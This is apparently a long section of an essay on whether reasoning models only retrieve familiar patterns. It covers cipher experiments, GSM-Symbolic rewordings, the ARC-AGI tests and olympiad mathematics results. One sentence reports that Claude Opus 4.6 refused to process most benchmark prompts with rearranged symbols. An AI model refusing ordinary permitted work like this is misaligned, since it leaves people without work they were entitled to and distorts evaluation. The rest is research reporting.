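Rarity tests the overlap claim better than length does, because a tester can vary how common a problem is without making it longer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this with o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. A year earlier, they had argued that language models perform better on probable text and common tasks because they were trained to predict the next word. In the new paper, they tested whether training for reasoning had removed this effect.

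One set of experiments varied the probability of the correct answer. Decoding a shift cipher (the Caesar cipher in Chollet's example) takes the same work whether the result is an ordinary sentence or an unlikely string of words. o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages correctly when the answers were most probable and 47% when they were least probable. It also did better on probable answers when it decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words and swapped certain words with their neighbors. In all of these tasks it used more intermediate tokens when the answer was improbable.

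A person decoding by hand would probably also do somewhat better on sensible messages, because a word that makes no sense is a sign of a mistake. But someone who applies the rule correctly to each letter does not need that check, and without it o1-preview failed on more than half of the least probable messages. Among this section's results on reasoning models, this one fits the overlap claim most closely.

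o1-preview did better in the experiments on rare tasks. McCoy and colleagues paired a common version of each of five tasks with a rare one, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Older models did much worse on at least some of the rare versions. o1-preview did about equally well on both, scoring 100% on ordinary acronyms and 99.9% on the unusual kind. It also decoded messages shifted by 12 letters, which is rare online, about as well as those with the common shift of 13, as long as the message was probable. In June 2024, Chollet had expected the language models of the time to fail on unfamiliar shifts. o1-preview, released three months later, largely overcame this kind of difficulty.

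McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy to expose a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with i, o1-preview sorted the list much more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the coded messages were less probable, it did better with a shift of 13 than a shift of 12. Even on the easier versions, where it was equally accurate on common and rare variants, it used far more tokens for the rare cipher and the rare acronyms.

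This suggests that unfamiliar problems first make a reasoning model write more tokens, and lower its accuracy only when the task is hard enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote more tokens on renamed planning problems, which fits this pattern.

McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the sensitivity to probability. Any system that generates text by predicting it may lean toward probable strings, and a system that weighs several lines of thought may prefer the one with the most plausible answer. They conclude that training for reasoning can reduce this sensitivity but might not remove it, which fits the fact that DeepSeek built R1 on a pretrained network. However, the evidence on ciphers comes from a single preview model released in September 2024, and the size of the effect may well have changed since.

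### Reworded school arithmetic

An earlier Apple paper, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), tested models on reworded problems. It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also included harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an added remark that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

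In one problem with an irrelevant detail added, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
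| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | 53.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to copy reasoning steps from their training data. Their results support this much better for some models than for others. GPT-4o, which lacked the o1 models' reasoning training, scored almost as well when the names and numbers changed, and o1-preview scored about as well with two extra conditions as without them. Only the irrelevant remarks sharply lowered every model's score.

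Some of those remarks can be read in more than one way. In one question, a buyer of ten loaves and ten muffins plans to donate three loaves and two muffins, and the solver has to say how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The expected answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, as some people might. Mirzadeh and colleagues appeal to what one would expect of a grade-school student but do not compare the models' scores with students' scores. The errors in the kiwi question and in a question about school supplies are harder to excuse. In the school supplies question, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices because prices had been lower the year before.

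Many models scored lower when the names and numbers in problems were changed, but this finding has not held up well. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the drop would not be significant under a statistical test proposed by critics. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalyzed 20 models and found a significant effect in only 8. It also found that the new questions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which explained part or all of the decline for several models. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns learned in training. The other affected models failed for several reasons, including weak arithmetic and losing track of which number belonged to what.

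### Reworded problems in 2026

Newer models have lost less accuracy on reworded problems, and the best have lost very little. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic. With step-by-step prompting, the model's accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the modified versions than on the originals.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of harder problems, from the 2024 and 2025 invitational examinations, in 13 ways. Some changes rearranged the symbols, so a model had to reconstruct the problem before solving it. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%. All the models did fairly well when the changes only substituted words. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to process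 most of the prompts with rearranged symbols, which is not evidence about recall.

These examinations were public before the models came out, which limits what the small losses can show. A model that has memorized a problem's answer may recognize the problem in a new form, and rewording that leaves the answer unchanged would not reveal this. *Magenta* (2026) partly avoids this difficulty by using the 2026 examination. When another model paraphrased every problem, K2-Horizon-375B's score fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and a much smaller version's score fell from 80.0% to 70.0%. These drops amount to one problem and three problems out of 30, so the larger model's drop could easily be chance. *Magenta* describes changing the quantities as well, so that the answer changes, as a stronger test. GSM-Symbolic does change them, so Claude Haiku 4.5's small loss there is more informative than the benchmark's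 easy problems would suggest.

Typing errors cause more trouble than paraphrase. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added simulated keyboard mistakes to questions for GPT-5.4. With its reasoning mode on, the model lost 14.7 percentage points on average, the largest drop among the leading systems tested. Its scores on clean text were nearly the same with the mode on or off. Scores fell most on school mathematics questions. The study attributes the weakness to the way models split text into tokens, since a misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar pieces. Unfamiliar text did hurt the model, as the overlap claim predicts, but typing errors can also make questions harder for anyone to read, and the test does not show how much of the loss comes from that.

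The prediction that accuracy falls when wording changes therefore held for most 2024 models and still holds for small open models. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro falls by only 3% to 8% when the problem stays legible, which is too little to conclude that such models mainly match the surface of a question to stored text.

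## Novel abstraction puzzles: the ARC tests

Even when reworded, an arithmetic question is still of a type that appears many times in training data. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to avoid this problem. Each ARC task has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples and apply to a new case, so a stored answer should be useless. For years, base language models scored close to zero. Reasoning models have since nearly solved the original test and its first successor, and they have done well on a third version that uses games instead of puzzles.

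### A small puzzle and two rules that fit it

An ARC task shows a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 cells on a side, with ten possible colors for each cell. A single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce every cell of the output correctly. The rules draw on simple ideas. For example, *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes tasks that involve extending a diagonal line from an object to a boundary, recognizing a shape after a rotation, and comparing quantities.

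The puzzle below imitates one from ConceptARC, a set of easier tasks in the same format. Testers usually give models the grids as digits, one for each color, so the table shows both forms.

| | Input row | As digits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue, red, green | 1 2 3 | red (2) |
| Example 2 | yellow, yellow, orange, yellow, yellow | 4 4 7 4 4 | orange (7) |
| Test | magenta, green, maroon | 6 3 9 | ? |

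Most people will see that the output is the middle cell, so the answer is green. If the examples had returned the first cell of each row, the answer would be magenta. The row "magenta, green, maroon" has no answer without its examples, so a model cannot have stored one.

The examples also fit a stranger rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 solved the original puzzle by finding the digits that occur least often and, if several tied, taking the second smallest. In the first example here, all three digits occur once, and the second smallest is 2. In the second example, only 7 occurs once. The rule happened to give the right answer in the original puzzle, but on the test row here it gives 6 (magenta), which is wrong.

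Claude is unlikely to have found such a rule in its training text. It inferred the rule from the examples, but the rule was a poor choice.

### New puzzles from familiar parts

In ARC, a task is novel if its rule is new, even though the ideas in the rule (middle, inside, largest) are familiar. This kind of novelty should defeat retrieval on both versions of the view. If a model mostly stores text, as Kambhampati holds, no stored passage is close to the answer and the model should fail. If it stores procedures, as Chollet holds, it may have one for finding the middle and another for recoloring, but it still has to combine them for a task it has never seen, which Chollet thinks retrieval cannot do.

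Developers can remove much of this novelty by training a model on so many puzzles that they cover most of the combinations. Novelty depends on the model's training as well as on the puzzle, so a puzzle that was novel for GPT-4 may not be for a model from 2026.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles from familiar parts for *ConceptARC at Scale*. Their program combines a layout (such as a hollow rectangle with small markers around it), a way of selecting objects (those inside the rectangle) and an action (turn them green). Changing the selection to "those above the rectangle" produces a different puzzle. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, compared with three test grids in ConceptARC.

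The eight open-weight reasoning models in the study averaged 31% on the new puzzles and 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023. Contamination may explain some of that gap, but the new puzzles may also be harder. Counting puzzles, for example, require a more awkward kind of output than the originals did.

The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that models do not apply rules robustly, which seems right. Still, if Qwen had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of puzzles, so it evidently applied some of the rules reliably.

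Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal states across puzzles. Puzzles with the same action, such as recoloring or moving, tended to produce similar states, even when they looked different and belonged to different concepts. In Qwen's middle layers, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same action than to that of one with a different action 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is roughly what one would expect if models store reusable procedures, and it is some of the first evidence from inside a network that bears on Chollet's picture. But the researchers say it is only a correlation, because they did not test whether the models use these states to produce their answers.

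### ARC-AGI-1, from zero to 97.5%

ARC Prize renamed the 2019 test ARC-AGI-1 when it added later versions. The scores below come from both public and hidden sets of tasks. The semi-private set is hidden, but to test a company's models, ARC Prize has to send the tasks to that company's servers, which carries a small risk of leaks.

| Date | System | Score | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
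| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| June 2024 | GPT-4o with Greenblatt's program sampling | 50% | Public evaluation |
| Late 2024 | ARC Prize contest, leading open entry | 53.5% | Private |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% | Semi-private |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | Semi-private |
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 53% | Semi-private |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | |

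The results for base models are some of the strongest evidence for the approximate retrieval view. The public ARC puzzles were probably in these models' training data, and the models still failed. People average 64% on the public evaluation set, according to Beger and colleagues. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) also found a large gap between GPT-4 and people on the easier ConceptARC tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. For comparison, the winner of the first contest in 2020 scored about 20% with a brute-force search over programs and no language model.

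Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, showed in June 2024 how much more a base model could do with help. He did this within days of Chollet's interview with Patel. His method had four steps:

1. He wrote each grid out as text in several forms, because GPT-4o reads images of grids badly, and added long prompts with worked reasoning.
2. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 short Python programs for each puzzle, every one a guess at the rule.
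3. A computer ran the programs on the puzzle's examples, and GPT-4o revised some of the promising ones after seeing what they got wrong.
4. The programs that best reproduced the examples determined the answer.

This works because the examples in an ARC puzzle can be used to reject wrong programs, though a program that reproduces them may still use the wrong rule, as with the "second smallest digit" above. Greenblatt's method is a generate-test loop, so it does not refute Kambhampati's claim about models working by themselves. It also fits Chollet's expectation that a language model combined with a search over programs would do well. The result was on public puzzles, and the best score on the harder private set at the time was 34%.

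Critics said that the intelligence in this system was mostly Greenblatt's, since he had designed the prompts and the representation of the grids. He replied that the method would not work without GPT-4o or a similar model, and that much weaker models would score almost nothing because they can hardly write code. The model did matter, because checking cannot help if none of the 8,000 programs is correct. But GPT-4o scored 5% without the loop, so its best guesses were far better than its typical ones.

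OpenAI's o3 was the first system to come close to solving ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tested it on 100 semi-private tasks in December 2024, in the two settings shown in the table. The larger setting used about 172 times as much computing power as the smaller. ARC Prize later estimated the costs at $26 and $4,560 per task, compared with about $5 to pay a person. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough.

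The result has two weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, and ARC Prize never tested a version without that training, so nobody knows how much it helped. OpenAI also never sold the model ARC Prize tested. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53% on the same set at medium effort. Later results do not have the second weakness. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic sells, reached 97.5% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

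### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the grids, but its tasks require reasoning in several steps and applying rules in sequence. A task takes people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the original. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks to make sure every one was solvable.

The released o3 scored about 3% on the second test. Chollet had guessed that even the high-compute version would score under 30%. The best entry in the 2025 contest, from a team at NVIDIA, reached 24% with a small model trained on artificial puzzles and then further on each test puzzle. By July 2026, about 16 months after the test's release, Opus 5 had scored 90.4%. Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also passed 90% at very low cost, having already passed 90% on the first test.

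### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win. ARC Prize's designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could play both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This makes novelty within the set measurable, though it can't show what a company has put in its training data.

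Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize's statement that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solved them all.

The score measures efficiency. For each level that a model completes, it earns

(human actions / model actions)²,

where the human figure comes from a middling first-time player among those who finished the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A model that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as the human earns 0.25 × 6/15 = 10%, although it completed 60% of the levels. A score of 10% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore quite different from 10% on the older tests, where it means one puzzle in ten.

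| Date | Model | ARC Prize's provider-neutral test | With the provider's memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The last column is there because of a dispute about the harness. Each action in these games takes a separate request. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between moves and has to rebuild its understanding of the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed Sol's poor result to this. OpenAI reran the model with two settings enabled. One kept its reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarized old parts of the conversation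 instead of cutting them off.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting 38.3% with the official 7.8%, a nearly fivefold increase, while OpenAI's title refers to a threefold one. The two scores probably come from different sets of games, since ARC Prize holds the hidden ones.

For Astra, ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the second, the Provider Adapter, as preserving the model's reasoning between requests and using compaction. Astra did better with it and cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The article also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because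 they used different harnesses. Astra's 62.7% and Opus 5's 30.2% are a fairer comparison.

But TNW's headline goes too far. An adapter that preserves memory gives the model no information about how any game works. ARC Prize had earlier tested a harness that Duke University researchers built around particular games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained people's knowledge of the games, which is why its benefits did not carry over. Chollet drew the same distinction in his July response to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them.

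Both of Astra's scores count against the view that models only retrieve, and its low number of actions is particularly hard to reconcile with that view. Because the game shows whether an action worked, a model could in principle use it as a verifier and guess until something succeeds, but the scoring penalizes this heavily. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, so it cannot have relied much on trial and error in the game, though it may have tried many possibilities in its intermediate tokens.

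OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, praising Astra's ability to handle novel environments. The quote is part of a product launch, so the figures are more useful than the praise. The most recent report, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), dated 28 October, contains no higher score.

It is unclear how novel the games were for the later models. Opus 4.6 came out before the test, but Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format was public. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor there than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a game with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern fits training on that type of game,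 though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The overlap claim predicts this kind of result. The coverage of Ning's results predates Astra and includes nothing comparable for that model.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

Beger and colleagues, most of them at the Santa Fe Institute, tested whether models that solve ARC-style puzzles have found the intended rule. They gave 480 ConceptARC test grids to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the output grid and the rule in words. They then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that fit the examples, and rules that do not fit them. For comparison, they used people's answers and explanations from an earlier study.

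The table covers correct answers only, with grids as text and with the models able to run Python code.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

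About 27% of the right answers from o3 and Gemini, and 19% of Claude's, came from unintended or wrong rules. For people the figure was about 7%, or 9% excluding unclassifiable explanations. In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digit for their color, and removed the first two. The digits are arbitrary labels, so this rule would fail if the puzzle's colors changed.

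The comparison with people has weaknesses. The people saw colored images while the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. Classifying the explanations also required judgment, although four raters working separately agreed on about 85% of a sample. The gap in overall competence is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of grids answered correctly for the intended reason, which is about 55% for o3 and between 54% and 68% for people, depending on how many of the unclassifiable explanations were sound.

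The study supports the claim that models generalize less reliably than their scores imply, but it gives much less support to the claim that they retrieve. A model that produces a rule such as "sort the shapes by size, then by digit" has combined steps in a new way to fit three or four examples. Beger and colleagues contrast shortcuts with humanlike abstraction, not with reasoning in general. Mitchell, who worked on the study, told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust these systems, which is a good reason to care about shortcuts whatever produces them.

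When Beger and colleagues showed the models images instead of digits, o3's score fell to 29.2% and the other two models' scores fell below 7%. All three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. They often recognized the idea but failed to draw the result, so the scores in this format understated their understanding.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) extended this work to newer models, using the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Besides producing the output grid for each task, a model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backward from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct output grid on 84% to 89% of the tasks. The five models tested passed all five extra tests on 21% to 58% of the tasks. On 50 new tasks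 that the team wrote by hand, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

Part of this fall is expected because passing five tests is harder than passing one. The testers also mostly used low reasoning effort and did not give the five tests to a group of people. The most telling result does not depend on the number of tests a model had to pass. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but then answered one of the other tests wrongly, its wrong answer agreed with the program only about 21% of the time. The model had stated the rule correctly and then failed to apply it in a fresh conversation. This resembles the uneven execution on long puzzles more than a failure to find the rule.

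### Training on puzzles of the same kind

ARC Prize itself makes the best case for discounting the high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could have a model invent ARC-like tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning, over and over, until the training data covers most of the possible puzzles. ARC Prize believes this has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally".

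Its evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's color code. This shows that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material, but not that Google trained it on millions of artificial puzzles.

Beger and colleagues measured part of the effect by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which changes nothing about the puzzles, and testing GPT-5.2 twice on the public evaluation sets.

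| Test | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

GPT-5.2 evidently depended partly on the familiar format, as the overlap claim predicts. But it solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks in a format it had probably never seen, while GPT-4o had solved 5% in the familiar one. Familiarity with the digits therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement. Swapping symbols does not rule out that the model benefited from training on puzzles with similar rules.

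### Replacing a beaten test

ARC Prize has replaced its test with a harder one each time models came close to solving it, and critics could reasonably suspect it of moving the goalposts. It has given three reasons. First, by December 2024 ARC-AGI-1 no longer distinguished well between systems, and a combination of many low-cost contest entries could score 81% on its private set. Second, ARC Prize defines its target as the gap between AI and people, which changes as AI improves. Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Third, models can be trained on similar puzzles, which is a problem for any test that keeps its format for long.

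These are ordinary reasons to build a new test, and ARC Prize did not invent them after the fact. It had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, and Chollet had said many times during 2024 that solving ARC would not amount to general intelligence. He also credited o3 with doing something earlier models could not. Changing the test would be unfair only if someone used the new one to defend an old claim, because a forecast about ARC made in 2024 has to be judged by ARC as it was then.

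ARC Prize's explanation of what models lack deserves more suspicion. In March 2026 it wrote that reasoning models do well only where their base model has broad knowledge of the subject and training can use exact feedback on correctness. It said they had some fluid intelligence, or ability to adapt to new tasks, but remained tied to training on particular kinds of task. The scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to confirm this. Six months later, Astra outplayed the median person on most levels of games that ARC Prize had designed to be unlike anything familiar. OpenAI may have trained Astra extensively on similar games, but without evidence of that, it is more likely that ARC Prize's explanation was too pessimistic.

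### Verdicts on the abstraction claims

In June 2024, Chollet doubted that a language model would score 80% on ARC within a year. He added that if a model did, one would also have to look at how it had done so.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Base language models, answering directly, cannot solve novel abstraction puzzles | Held |
| No language model scores 80% on ARC by 11 June 2025, without the rider | Failed |
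| The same forecast, with the rider | Held only on a narrower reading |

Without the rider, only the score, the date and the tester matter. ARC Prize ran the test, and the o3 preview scored 87.5% on hidden tasks about six months before the deadline. The cheaper setting reached only 75.7%, and the public could not use this model, but Chollet's doubt was not about price or release dates.

With the rider, o3's score does not count, because OpenAI had trained the model on ARC's public puzzles and Chollet had asked for one whose training did not try to anticipate the test. No other language model is known to have reached 80% by the deadline. This reading has a clear basis in what Chollet said beforehand, but it is weak. The three-quarters of the public training set that OpenAI used is about 300 puzzles, far from the "millions or billions" he had in mind when he spoke of memorization, although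 OpenAI did not disclose whether it used others. More importantly, Chollet examined how o3 had reached its score and concluded that the model could adapt to tasks it had never encountered.

A defender of the forecast could say instead that o3 was not a language model in the relevant sense. The day ARC Prize published its analysis, the programmer Simon Willison linked to it and wondered whether o3 still counted as a language model, since it seemed to do more than predict the next token. Chollet suspected that it searched through many lines of reasoning. But nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it did, and Patel had asked about the biggest model available, not a particular design.

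Knoop's separate prediction, that the open contest would take years to win, has been more accurate. Nobody had won the grand prize by the end of the 2025 contest.

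## Contest mathematics

ARC's designers tried to make every puzzle unlike anything in a model's training data. Problems in mathematical olympiads, contests for the strongest school students, are novel in a weaker sense. They are new each year, but decades of earlier problems and solutions are public, and the same techniques recur in them. A model that solves a new olympiad problem cannot have copied the whole proof, but it may have assembled it from steps that occur many times in its training text. Success at olympiads is therefore evidence against the idea that models recall whole answers, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they recall methods.

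### How far familiar techniques go

The best-known contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), dates from 1959. Contestants work on six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Graders award up to seven points per problem, with partial credit, so a perfect score is 42.

A limited stock of methods can solve many olympiad geometry problems. AlphaGeometry 2, a Google DeepMind program, uses a language model to suggest extra points to add to the diagram and a rule-based engine to deduce what follows. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the program solves 84% of the geometry problems set at the IMO over 25 years. Most of those problems evidently require only the engine's rules and some well-chosen extra points. Chollet's remark that a finite stock of memorized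 patterns is enough for the usual reasoning benchmarks seems to fit olympiad geometry well.

### The answer and the proof

Many mathematics tests for language models check only the final answer, while an olympiad grader reads the whole argument. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows how much easier the first can be. It asks for all positive integers k such that

(C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

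is an integer for every positive integer n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n.

For n = 2 the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1) / 3. Dividing 2ᵏ by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when k is even and 2 when k is odd, so the result is an integer only for even k, which rules out every odd k. Trying k = 2 and k = 4 on a few small values of n gives an integer each time (for k = 4 and n = 3, it is 164 / 4 = 41). These checks are enough to guess the correct answer, all even k, but proving that every even k works for every n is nearly all of the work.

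Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave this problem to eleven reasoning models, and none averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven. One of them, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify but gave its final answer as 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single answer in a marked box. They also found that models often checked a pattern on small cases and then asserted it in general, which usually gives the right answer but isn't a proof. DeepSeek's training of R1 rewarded correct answers and left out proofs, so one would expect the model to be better at finding answers than at proving them.

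### Silver in 2024, with a proof checker

The first strong IMO result came from a system built around a proof checker. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of that year's six problems, earning 28 points, one short of gold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, scored the solutions under the IMO's rules.

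People first translated the problems into formal mathematical language. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. AlphaProof uses a language model to generate candidate solutions, then searches over possible steps in Lean to prove or disprove them. DeepMind trained it on millions of problems and used each proof that Lean accepted to strengthen the model. The training continued during the contest on self-generated variants of the contest problems.

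AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including one that only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. Some solutions took up to three days, and neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

None of this conflicts with Kambhampati's position. AlphaProof is a generate-test loop with a sound verifier, much like his LLM-Modulo proposal, and Lean guarantees that its proofs are correct. The extra training during the contest resembles Jack Cole's fine-tuning on each ARC puzzle, which Chollet distinguished from ordinary use of a language model.

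### From under 5% to gold in 2025

Language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose did much worse at first. Petrov and colleagues tested such models on the 2025 USAMO, which, like the IMO, has six proof problems worth seven points each. Testing began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have seen them in training. Each model tried every problem four times. Two experts independently graded each solution against a marking scheme, and in the first round they did not know which model had written it.

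Seven of the eleven models, including R1, o1-pro and Claude 3.7, averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of 42, or less than 5%. Only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The other four did better, earning most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. A May version of R1 averaged 12.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. Of these four, only Gemini was available before the problems became public, so the other three scores are weaker evidence. Petrov and colleagues concluded that the models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning".

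The IMO took place that July, less than two months after DeepSeek released the May version of R1. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. It worked from the official problem statements in ordinary language and finished within the 4.5-hour limit. IMO coordinators graded the proofs, and Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score.

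OpenAI reported that an experimental model had also solved five problems and earned the same score. But Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad* relays a report that OpenAI had not formally entered. Three former IMO medalists independently graded each proof for OpenAI, according to The Himalaya Times (2025). Dolinar also cautioned that the organizers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had intervened.

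*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* criticizes even the official grading, describing company representatives who walked around the closing party with laptops and asked for marks on the spot. Normally coordinators use confidential marking schemes and confer with one another to keep marks consistent. The complaint is fair, but it probably does not change the result, because both companies published their proofs. A commenter who read the solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 thought all of them would most likely get full marks.

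### The 2026 contests

Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev were among the researchers who worked on the 2025 USAMO test and repeated it on the 2026 contest. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98%, compared with 30% for the best model a year earlier. A jury of language models graded the proofs, and the researchers then reviewed every solution by hand. The score would be less impressive if GPT-5.5's training data extended past March, when the problems came out, but that alone would probably not explain such a large improvement.

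At the 2026 IMO in July, the organizers graded some AI entries and outsiders graded others. The table keeps them apart.

| System | Points out of 42 | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO graders |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO graders, according to the company |
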